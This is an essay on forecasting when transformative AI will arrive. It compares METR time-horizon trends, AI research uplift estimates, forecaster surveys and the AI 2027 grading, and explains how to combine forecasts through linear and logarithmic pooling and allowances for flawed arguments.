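Kwa (2026) tried another approach in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. A Cobb-Douglas function then gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

He checked this against a more general function with an extra parameter for how easily code can substitute for other research work. The answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of values for that parameter. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made them much faster at coding for them to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, so a smaller speedup is enough. The simple formula is this robust partly by luck, because the two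 effects nearly cancel when output has risen about 7.4-fold.

The value of the code affects the result more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is METR's rough central estimate from an earlier experiment, uplift falls further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though he noted that others at METR disagree.

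This estimate can't be used directly in his February model, because the two define uplift differently. The July figure is for *serial* uplift, in which each researcher works faster. In the February model, 1/(1 − f) is *parallel* uplift, which is like hiring more researchers. A forecaster who ignores the difference would take an uplift of 2.5 to mean that 60% of research was automated by the spring of 2026, and the hand calculation would give January 2031. If serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, as in the AI Futures Model, 2.5 corresponds to about six times as many researchers. Automation is then 84%, and the date is August 2029. This mistake is easy to make with a short formula, because the forecaster fills in only one number and either meaning seems to fit.

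A company's progress also speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which overall progress depends on researcher uplift to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic had said in April its speedup was well short of twofold, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate.

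### How much the agreement is worth

Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. His colleague David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which moves the midpoint of the hand calculation to spring 2032. The AI Futures Project likewise says that only some of its values rest on data, so its larger number of parameters does not mean that it used more measurements.

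Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but he considers this infeasible because the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. It does make near-term predictions. In the hand calculation, automation reaches 60% in January 2027 and 78% a year later, so parallel uplift would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 and then 4.6. Better measurements of uplift could show within two years whether the curve is roughly right.

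Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That is reasonable, but the agreement only weakly confirms the date, because he derived his model from the larger one. In both, automation follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and software follows the same growth equation. If some AI research tasks remain hard to automate even with much more effective compute, both models will give dates that are too early. The two forecasts also concern different milestones, since an automated coder does only the coding.

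The agreement between the two models suggests that the median date doesn't depend much on the parts Kwa removed, which modeled research taste separately and allowed full automation. The agreement provides no information about the parts he kept. One commenter added bottlenecks to Kwa's model, expecting a large effect, and found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power made a much bigger difference, and both models rely on similar assumptions about these.

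Kwa goes further and expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. For him, hitting a wall includes slower growth in computing power and staff around 2030 with no new way to turn resources into better AI. These exceptions cover much of what forecasters disagree about. Someone who gives that slowdown in resources a 40% chance could accept his claim and still think superhuman AI researchers are quite likely to arrive after 2036.

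### Drawing the curves by hand

If most of the numbers in a model are guesses, a forecaster might do just as well by guessing the answer directly. The blogger dynomight argues in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that equations help most when a process follows well-understood rules with complicated consequences. Climate forecasts meet both conditions, but a forecast of how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105 doesn't, because a simulation would have to cover most of world politics. The number of nuclear-armed countries rose by nine in the past 80 years, so a forecaster would do better to start from about 18 and adjust.

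dynomight was writing about the simpler method in *AI 2027*, which essentially predicts how fast one line on a graph will rise. He saw little point in using a formal model for that. Instead, he drew 50 curves that seemed plausible to him over METR's data for 80% success and counted how many had reached each horizon by a given year.

| | One-month horizon | One-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
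| Curves that reach it by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| Median date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

Only 54% of the curves reach a ten-year horizon by 2050, so 90% of all the curves can't have reached it by 2045. The percentiles must therefore cover only the curves that reach the horizon. The median across all 50 curves is between 2045 and 2050, instead of 2037.7. Drawing the curves avoids technical arguments about equations, but the forecaster still has to do the statistics correctly.

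His criticism applies less to the AI Futures Model, which has separate variables for computing power, labor and software, as he thought a useful simulation should. The model meets his second condition, because feedback between these variables is hard to follow in one's head, but it doesn't clearly meet the first. Daniel Kokotajlo calls it the best existing model of how AI might automate AI research, though he says the process is very poorly understood. He also thinks people should use such a model only after working through simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible at all and whether serious experts expect it.

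Fifty hand-drawn curves may give as good a median date as either model, and nobody has evidence that they are worse. Equations are more useful for conditional questions. The AI Futures Project changed its model in August partly to estimate what would happen if governments limited the computing power available for AI development. A forecaster could redraw her curves for that case, but she would have to guess how much the limit would slow software progress.

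## How simple AI forecasts have fared

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can say yet which forecast of it will be the most accurate. Some have already failed because their dates have passed. Forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue, and enough of these have reached their dates to be compared with what happened.

### METR's trend a year later

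When METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, its headline model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February and which had a horizon of about an hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of the paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend implies a horizon of

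1 hour × 2^(346/207) = 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12.

METR had already noticed that the models of 2024 were improving faster. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gave a doubling time of 104 days for those models alone. The revised version, which added OpenAI's o3, gives 143 days. The table extends all three rates from February 2025. Its 80% column starts from 15 minutes, the time horizon METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate.

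| Trend | Doubling time | 50% horizon, February 2026 | 80% horizon, February 2026 | 50% horizon of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 48 minutes | March 2028 |
| 2024 models, revised paper | 143 days | 5.4 hours | 80 minutes | March 2027 |
| 2024 models, first version | 104 days | 10 hours | 150 minutes | August 2026 |
| Measured | | About 12 hours | 70 minutes | Perhaps fall 2026 |

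At 50% success, the fastest rate gave the most accurate forecast, and the long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. The last column supports the same conclusion, since METR reportedly found in November 2026 that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. But at 80% success, the 143-day rate was closest, and the fastest rate's forecast was too high by a factor of two.

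Crediting the method with the 10-hour forecast would be hindsight. The first version of the paper warned that extrapolating from 2024 models alone would not be robust, and the revised version lengthened the estimated doubling time by more than a third. A forecaster in March 2025 who gave the 207-day and 104-day rates equal weight, averaging on a log scale, would have predicted 5.7 hours, less than half of what METR measured.

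METR (2025) gave a wider range in the blog post that announced the paper. It was fairly confident that the horizon doubles one to four times a year, which implies a horizon of between 1.9 and 14 hours by February 2026. The result falls inside that range, but almost any result would have unless progress had stopped.

METR also changed its task suite in January 2026 and corrected its analysis in March. The starting point held up, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes on the new suite. The endpoint is less certain, because the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it raised Opus 4.6's by the same proportion, the old suite would have given about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the long-run prediction of 3.2 hours. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, which excludes the long-run prediction but not the prediction of 5.4 hours.

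In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

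Several of the models behind the 2024 trend had horizons inside this easy region. A forecaster who knew that in early 2025 would have had good reason to expect slower growth above 30 minutes, but growth in the horizon at 50% success did not slow. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they note that 29% of the tasks lack valid human times and rely on an expert's estimate.

METR's longer-range forecast also looks too late. The revised paper predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That horizon is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. Even if growth immediately slowed to one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would reach a month by April 2028, before the interval begins. The interval accounted only for noise in the data, and Kwa and colleagues said that real forecasts would have larger errors.

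### A survey about 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, also surveyed 421 people about what they expected from AI in 2025, leaving them free to use any method. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes their answers. Most participants had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

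| Question | Value at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
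| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Scores exceeded the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold, and their largest underestimate was of revenue. They were unusually optimistic about AI progress, so general skepticism about AI doesn't explain the revenue error.

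Extrapolation would have done somewhat better than the median forecast on revenue if it had started from an accurate figure. Todd's figures imply that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. Another year of 3.2-fold growth from $6.4 billion gives $20.5 billion, which is closer than the median forecast but still a third too low. The same growth from $4.7 billion gives $15 billion, slightly worse than the median. Using an accurate starting figure mattered more here than choosing between judgment and extrapolation.

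On the benchmarks, "plain extrapolation" can mean different methods that give very different forecasts. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% almost overnight. A line through those two points reaches 100% within months, while a line that leaves out o3 hardly rises. Some forecasters also forgot that scores have a maximum, and several forecasts for RE-Bench were above its highest possible score of about 1.82.

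On RE-Bench, forecasters who relied on past rates of improvement tended to predict a score between 0.9 and 1.2, and the actual score was 1.13. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks the forecasts were too low partly because people reasoned that the tasks looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some people argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and their forecasts were too high. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI later found that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty tests.

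### The Forecasting Research Institute's record

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer and more demanding exercise with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, rewarding them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

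Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

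Extrapolating the trend would probably have predicted MATH scores better than either group did. The best score rose from about 7% in early 2021 to 50% in mid-2022, so anyone who extended that rise would have expected a score near the maximum well before 2025. The Olympiad had no comparable series of scores, because no AI system had come close to a medal. Extrapolation can't help with a question like that unless the forecaster first finds a way to measure progress toward the outcome.

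The institute's 2026 panel will allow a clearer test of expert forecasts against Kokotajlo's doubling time, because its median expert expects the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours about three years later than that doubling time implies.

The institute has also made its own extrapolation, using ForecastBench, its benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. It extended the trend in scores and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range that ran into 2027. In July 2026 it announced that AI had done so, a few months ahead of the central estimate.

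Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters is disputed. On some questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse than they would have by copying that price. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none had beaten this very simple method, not even the superforecasters' median or the AI system ranked above them. An AI system can therefore approach the superforecasters on those questions without being good at forecasting.

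### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is a detailed forecast with enough dated predictions to test in the same way. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, so it is fair to treat the dates as predictions, even though some of its authors expected later dates.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared actual AI progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. On its quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. AI Futures Project raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025 onward, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

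Individual predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, higher than the predicted $18 billion. A $500 billion valuation came in October rather than June. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now puts the real lead at two months or less.

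The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group averaged by category instead because it considers computing power a poor guide to AI capability. That reason is sensible, but the group chose the method while grading itself.

A pace also depends on the starting value. The scenario got a very low grade for its forecast of how much AI speeds up research. One of the graders said in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. The low grade is therefore partly due to a mistake about the starting value, which is easy to get wrong because nobody measures the speed-up well.

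The group's model predicted the 80% time horizon better than METR's long-run trend did. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model predicted, while the 207-day rate was about a third too low by February 2026. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the group had picked that trajectory from many simulation runs as typical of those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the mistaken graph the group had first circulated.

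Kokotajlo has a longer record. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as nearly all correct. The errors it lists include events that came earlier than he expected, such as American limits on chip exports (2022 instead of 2024) and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy (2022 instead of 2025). He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's story is also one of many that people wrote about AI in those years, and readers remember it because it went well.

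### Predictions that came too early

Unlike the forecasts above, which underestimated AI, predictions of human-level AI have mostly overestimated how soon it would arrive. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

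These forecasts were mostly expert judgments rather than calculations readers could check, so they are stronger evidence against trusting founders' confidence than against trusting simple arguments. Moravec's forecast for 2010 is the clearest case of a worked calculation that failed, although it was right about computing power.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave dates for human-level AI and found that people tended to expect it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Sarma and colleagues call this the "moving horizon" and caution that the data set is small. If forecasters would say "20 years" whatever the state of AI, their forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

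Recent forecasts don't fit the pattern well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven in only six years. Forecasters are evidently responding to something, although they could all be overreacting to the same impressive products. Metaculus also uses a less demanding definition of AGI than most surveys.

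Predictions of early AI breakthroughs continued to fail in 2025. Elon Musk had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. One commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin's company missed his end-of-year date for AGI, which he defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. He had offered to bet up to $100,000 that the company would meet that date.

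Anthropic has said that it expects powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a prominent prediction that can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* specified what would count as the prediction coming true and put the chance of that at around 6%.

Both lists suffer from selection bias. People repeat bold forecasts that failed because the failures are funny, and nobody collects the many cautious forecasts from the 1960s that correctly predicted nothing would happen soon. The survey and the tournament avoid this problem because the organizers fixed the questions in advance. However, the questions lean toward things that were easy to measure, which are also where AI has improved fastest.

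### From benchmark to economy

A trend argument has two premises, that its measure will keep growing and that this growth will produce the milestone. Successful benchmark forecasts support only the first premise. Suppose a forecaster assigns 30% to the view that scores will keep rising and soon transform the economy, 30% to the view that they will keep rising without doing so, and 40% to a slowdown. She then sees a year of rapid gains, which had a 90% chance under either of the first two views and 30% under the third. Her probabilities become 41%, 41% and 18%. She now has good reason to doubt the slowdown, but no new reason to prefer the first view to the second.

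In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made similarly accurate forecasts. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results provide little evidence about whose timelines are better. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores matter much.

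METR's own paper gives some reason for that doubt. METR staff rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or limited resources. The tasks averaged 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But success rates rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so messiness may delay useful AI without stopping it.

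METR also asked models from 2024 to resolve five real issues in its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code, and the models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. One issue took the maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed to resolve it in all 30 attempts. A forecast that uses a time horizon to predict when AI can replace experienced staff needs to allow for this gap. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, or roughly one to two years at recent rates.

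The economic measures of 2026 are mixed. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) asked in *The Customer Is the Builder* whether organizations have begun to build software with AI agents instead of buying it. The ability to build has grown quickly, but purchased software's share of American investment still rose, as did installations of the commercial programs they tracked. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool itself. Nobody has measured how much spending that displaced.

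Other measures have risen much less or not at all. In the same McKinsey research, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

People who expect transformative AI late can cite these figures as evidence that benchmark results don't carry over to the economy, but those who expect it early can reply that companies need time to reorganize, as factories did with electricity, so flat figures this soon are likely on either view. Malo and colleagues point out that the gap between what AI can do and what customers buy could come before a shift in the market, or it could last if maintenance, security and trust keep customers from switching.

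Revenue is the main exception, because it grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. But the three companies were earning $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about 0.03% of the world economy. Growth from that level is better evidence of demand for AI products than of an effect comparable to the industrial revolution.

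## Combining simple arguments with detailed evidence

No forecasting method has a record good enough to replace all the others, so a forecaster usually has several conflicting estimates. Suppose a base rate gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, a survey of experts gives 30%, and extrapolating a trend gives 60%. The forecaster can get very different answers depending on whether she starts from the base rate and updates it on the evidence behind the other two, or treats all three as complete forecasts and averages them.

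### Updating or averaging

If three analysts share a prior of 10% and each arrives at 30% after studying some evidence, the average of their forecasts is 30%, regardless of what evidence each studied.

Suppose three forecasters each start at 10% and move to 30%. If they all read the same report, their average of 30% is correct. But if each found independent evidence, the average is far too low. Moving from 10% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of 3.86, and three independent ratios multiply to about 57, which raises the 10% prior to 86%. Averaging therefore suits forecasts that rest mostly on the same evidence, but when each argument adds something new, forecasters should update the prior on each one.

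A base rate like Davidson's works best as a prior. A measurement, such as a new time horizon, belongs in an update, because it yields a forecast only after someone estimates how likely it would be under different arrival dates. A survey median or a simulation's output already combines a prior with evidence. If the surveyed experts considered time horizons when they answered, a forecaster who updates separately on the survey and on those time horizons counts the time horizons twice.

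A forecaster can use METR's measurements to update a prior, or she can extend the trend in them to a given date and average the resulting probability for that date with other forecasts. If she does both, she counts the same measurements twice.

### Two ways to average

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, the three forecasts give

(5% + 30% + 60%) / 3 = 32%

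The *logarithmic pool* averages on a different scale. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are 0.053, 0.429 and 1.5, so

(0.053 × 0.429 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.32, which is a probability of 24%

The two rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. If the base rate gave 0.01% instead of 5%, the linear pool would fall only to 30%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 4%. A forecast of zero would bring the logarithmic pool to zero whatever the other forecasts were. The median, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports for its panel, would stay at 30% in both cases.

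The linear pool is correct when exactly one forecast is right and each forecast's weight is the probability that it is the right one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that argues for the linear pool, gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%. If each expert is equally likely to be the right one, the probability is the average of the two forecasts, 5.5%.

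The situation is different when people have all considered the question as a whole, because each of them probably knows something and none is simply right. *Aggregating forecasts*, another forum post, cites published theoretical and empirical support for using the logarithmic pool. The main theoretical reason is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a new measurement is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The three forecasts rise to 14%, 56% and 82%, and their logarithmic pool is 49%. Updating the old pool of 24% also gives 49%.

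The linear pool doesn't have this property if the weights stay fixed. The average of the three updated forecasts is 51%, but updating the old average of 32% gives 58%. To make the two agree, the forecaster has to give more weight to whichever forecast made the measurement most likely.

The logarithmic pool's consistency also depends on everyone agreeing on the likelihood ratio, and on AI they often don't. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI says a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the company Mechanize is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress toward human-level AI. A high score that triples Lifland's odds might hardly change Mechanize's.

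### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Unequal weights improve an average only if the forecaster knows which forecasts are more accurate. Suppose two forecasts of a date have independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. Weighting them equally gives a variance of 0.75. The best possible weights, two-thirds on the better forecast and one-third on the worse, reduce it to 0.67. If the forecaster reverses these weights, the variance rises to 1.

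She gains 0.08 when she is right about which forecast is better and loses 0.25 when she is wrong, so she needs to be right more than three-quarters of the time. Nobody can know yet whether they are right that often about forecasts of transformative AI. The election model avoided the same problem by weighting its 27 variables equally.

An equally weighted average still depends on how she counts arguments. If she splits the trend into three versions that each give 60%, she has five forecasts instead of three, and their average rises from 32% to 43% even though she has learned nothing new. She can avoid this by averaging the three versions first and counting the result as one forecast.

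### What dependence does to an average

Suppose k estimates each have an error variance of s², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(ks² + k(k − 1)rs²) / k² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Four independent estimates leave a quarter of the variance. Four estimates correlated at 0.8 leave 0.8 + 0.2/4, or 85%.

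| Correlation | 2 estimates | 4 estimates | 10 estimates | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 82% | 80% |

If each estimate of a date has a typical error of five years, averaging four independent estimates reduces the error to 2.5 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still off by 4.6 years, and adding a hundred more estimates would only reduce that to about 4.5.

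Agreement between correlated estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. After adding methods based on uplift and revenue, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. An increase of that size seems about right, because if the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three methods makes the typical error only 7% smaller than using one. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high because the methods share some of their inputs.

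### Learning the weights from data

Data can set the weights when the competing rules make predictions about something people have already observed. Davidson uses the absence of AGI in this way. Take two of his rules, Laplace's and the one with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and give each a weight of 50% in 1956. The 64 failures to the end of 2020 had a probability of 1.5% under Laplace's rule and 82% under the other, so the weight on Laplace's rule falls to

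(0.5 × 0.015) / (0.5 × 0.015 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 1.8%

Laplace's rule gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036, and the 1/300 rule gives 4.2%. Averaging the two gives 12% with the original weights and 4.5% with the updated weights.

Davidson at first considered updating the weights optional, but then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose Alex gives 50% to the theory that a button makes a sound half the time, and 50% to the theory that it never does. He should then think there is at least a 50% chance that he will never hear a sound. If he keeps his weights fixed, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But three silent presses can't be less likely than permanent silence. Alex avoids the contradiction by trusting the second theory more after each silent press.

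Davidson's own forecast is a mixture of several rules. His weights before updating on the failures are as follows.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
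| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

A weighted average nearly reproduces the central forecast. The three kinds of trial give roughly 4%, 8% and 15%, and 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% is 8.1%. Davidson's more precise figure, after updating the weights, is 7.5%. The update matters little here because none of these rules made the failures very unlikely.

Davidson chose the starting weights by intuition, and 64 failures can't correct them much. If rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 start with weights of 50% each, the failures shift the weights only to 39% and 61%.

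He also explains how to include a firm belief that AGI is not imminent. A forecaster in 2021 who was sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 could count those years as failures in advance, which lowered the central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have since passed without AGI, so they now count as observed failures.

### Allowing for a wrong argument

Every probability that an argument gives is conditional on the argument being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences for rare catastrophes such as an accident at a particle collider. If X is the event, then

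P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

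Their examples suggest that a flaw rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. One statistical estimate put the share of papers that journals would retract under close scrutiny at between 0.1% and 1%, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

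Ord and colleagues point out that allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound matters little for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That holds when the argument is almost certainly sound, but no argument about AI timelines is. They suggest estimating soundness in three parts: the chance that the theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculation is correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so a model might be adequate for forecasting whether AGI arrives this century but not for forecasting which decade.

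For the trend that gives 60% by 2036, a forecaster might judge these chances to be 80%, 80% and 95%. Their product is 61%. If the trend argument fails, she still has to say how likely AGI is by 2036, and the natural figure is whatever she would believe without it. With 10% for that,

0.61 × 60% + 0.39 × 10% = 40%

The allowance also raises very low forecasts. If an equally reliable argument gave 1%, her forecast should be about 4.5%. An argument for late dates therefore can't justify near-certainty unless the argument itself is nearly certain to be right.

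Adding a second argument helps if the two can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 39% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only about 15%.

The linear pool has the same form as this equation, with one term for each set of assumptions. It usually leaves out a term for the case in which all of them are wrong. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the three forecasts averaging 32% all rest on wrong assumptions, and her probability in that case would be 10%, her overall probability is 27%.

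### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of using arguments to reach a conclusion. In *sequence thinking*, a person builds one model from a chain of best guesses and accepts what follows, however surprising. In *cluster thinking*, she considers what several perspectives imply about the question and limits how much any one of them can change her view, especially if it is uncertain. Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions but values sequence thinking for developing ideas and making them clear enough to criticize.

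The biological anchors forecast is a good example of a sequence of estimates, and one wrong estimate, the rate of software progress, was enough to spoil the result. A forecaster who also used a base rate and a survey would have been less exposed to that mistake.

Karnofsky's own forecast is closer to a cluster. Besides the base rate and the biological anchors, the evidence table in his summary of the arguments includes a survey of AI researchers that implied about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. His own probabilities for 2060 and 2100 are almost the same as the survey's. He didn't lower them by averaging in the base rate.

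The main objection to cluster thinking is that many weak arguments can share one error. Suppose the prior is 10% and four arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they raise the probability to 64%. Now suppose all four assume that gains on benchmarks carry over to real work. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and the arguments are worthless if it is false, the probability is halfway between 64% and 10%, or 37%. A fifth such argument raises it to 44%, and no number of them can raise it above 55%.

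Shared assumptions can be hard to notice. Davidson's base rate and Cotra's biological anchors share some, although they seem independent because one draws on the history of research and the other on the brain. Davidson gives 25 percentage points of his central weighting to rules whose first-trial probability he set using the lifetime and evolution anchors. If those anchors are misleading, both forecasts are less reliable.

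So the number of perspectives matters less than the number of different ways they could fail. Sequence thinking helps because the forecaster must write out each argument's premises to see which ones overlap.

### How forecasters weigh arguments in practice

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten published forecasts of transformative AI or AGI and asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each. It treated the five forecasts based on explicit models separately from the five based on people's judgment. The models received these weights.

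| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Forecast by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 14–83% | 47% |
| Davidson's base rate | 28% | 8–50% | 11% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 16% | 4–29% | 8% |
| Count of insights still missing | 3% | 0–15% | 8% |
| Emulating a human brain | 3% | 0–7% | 25% |

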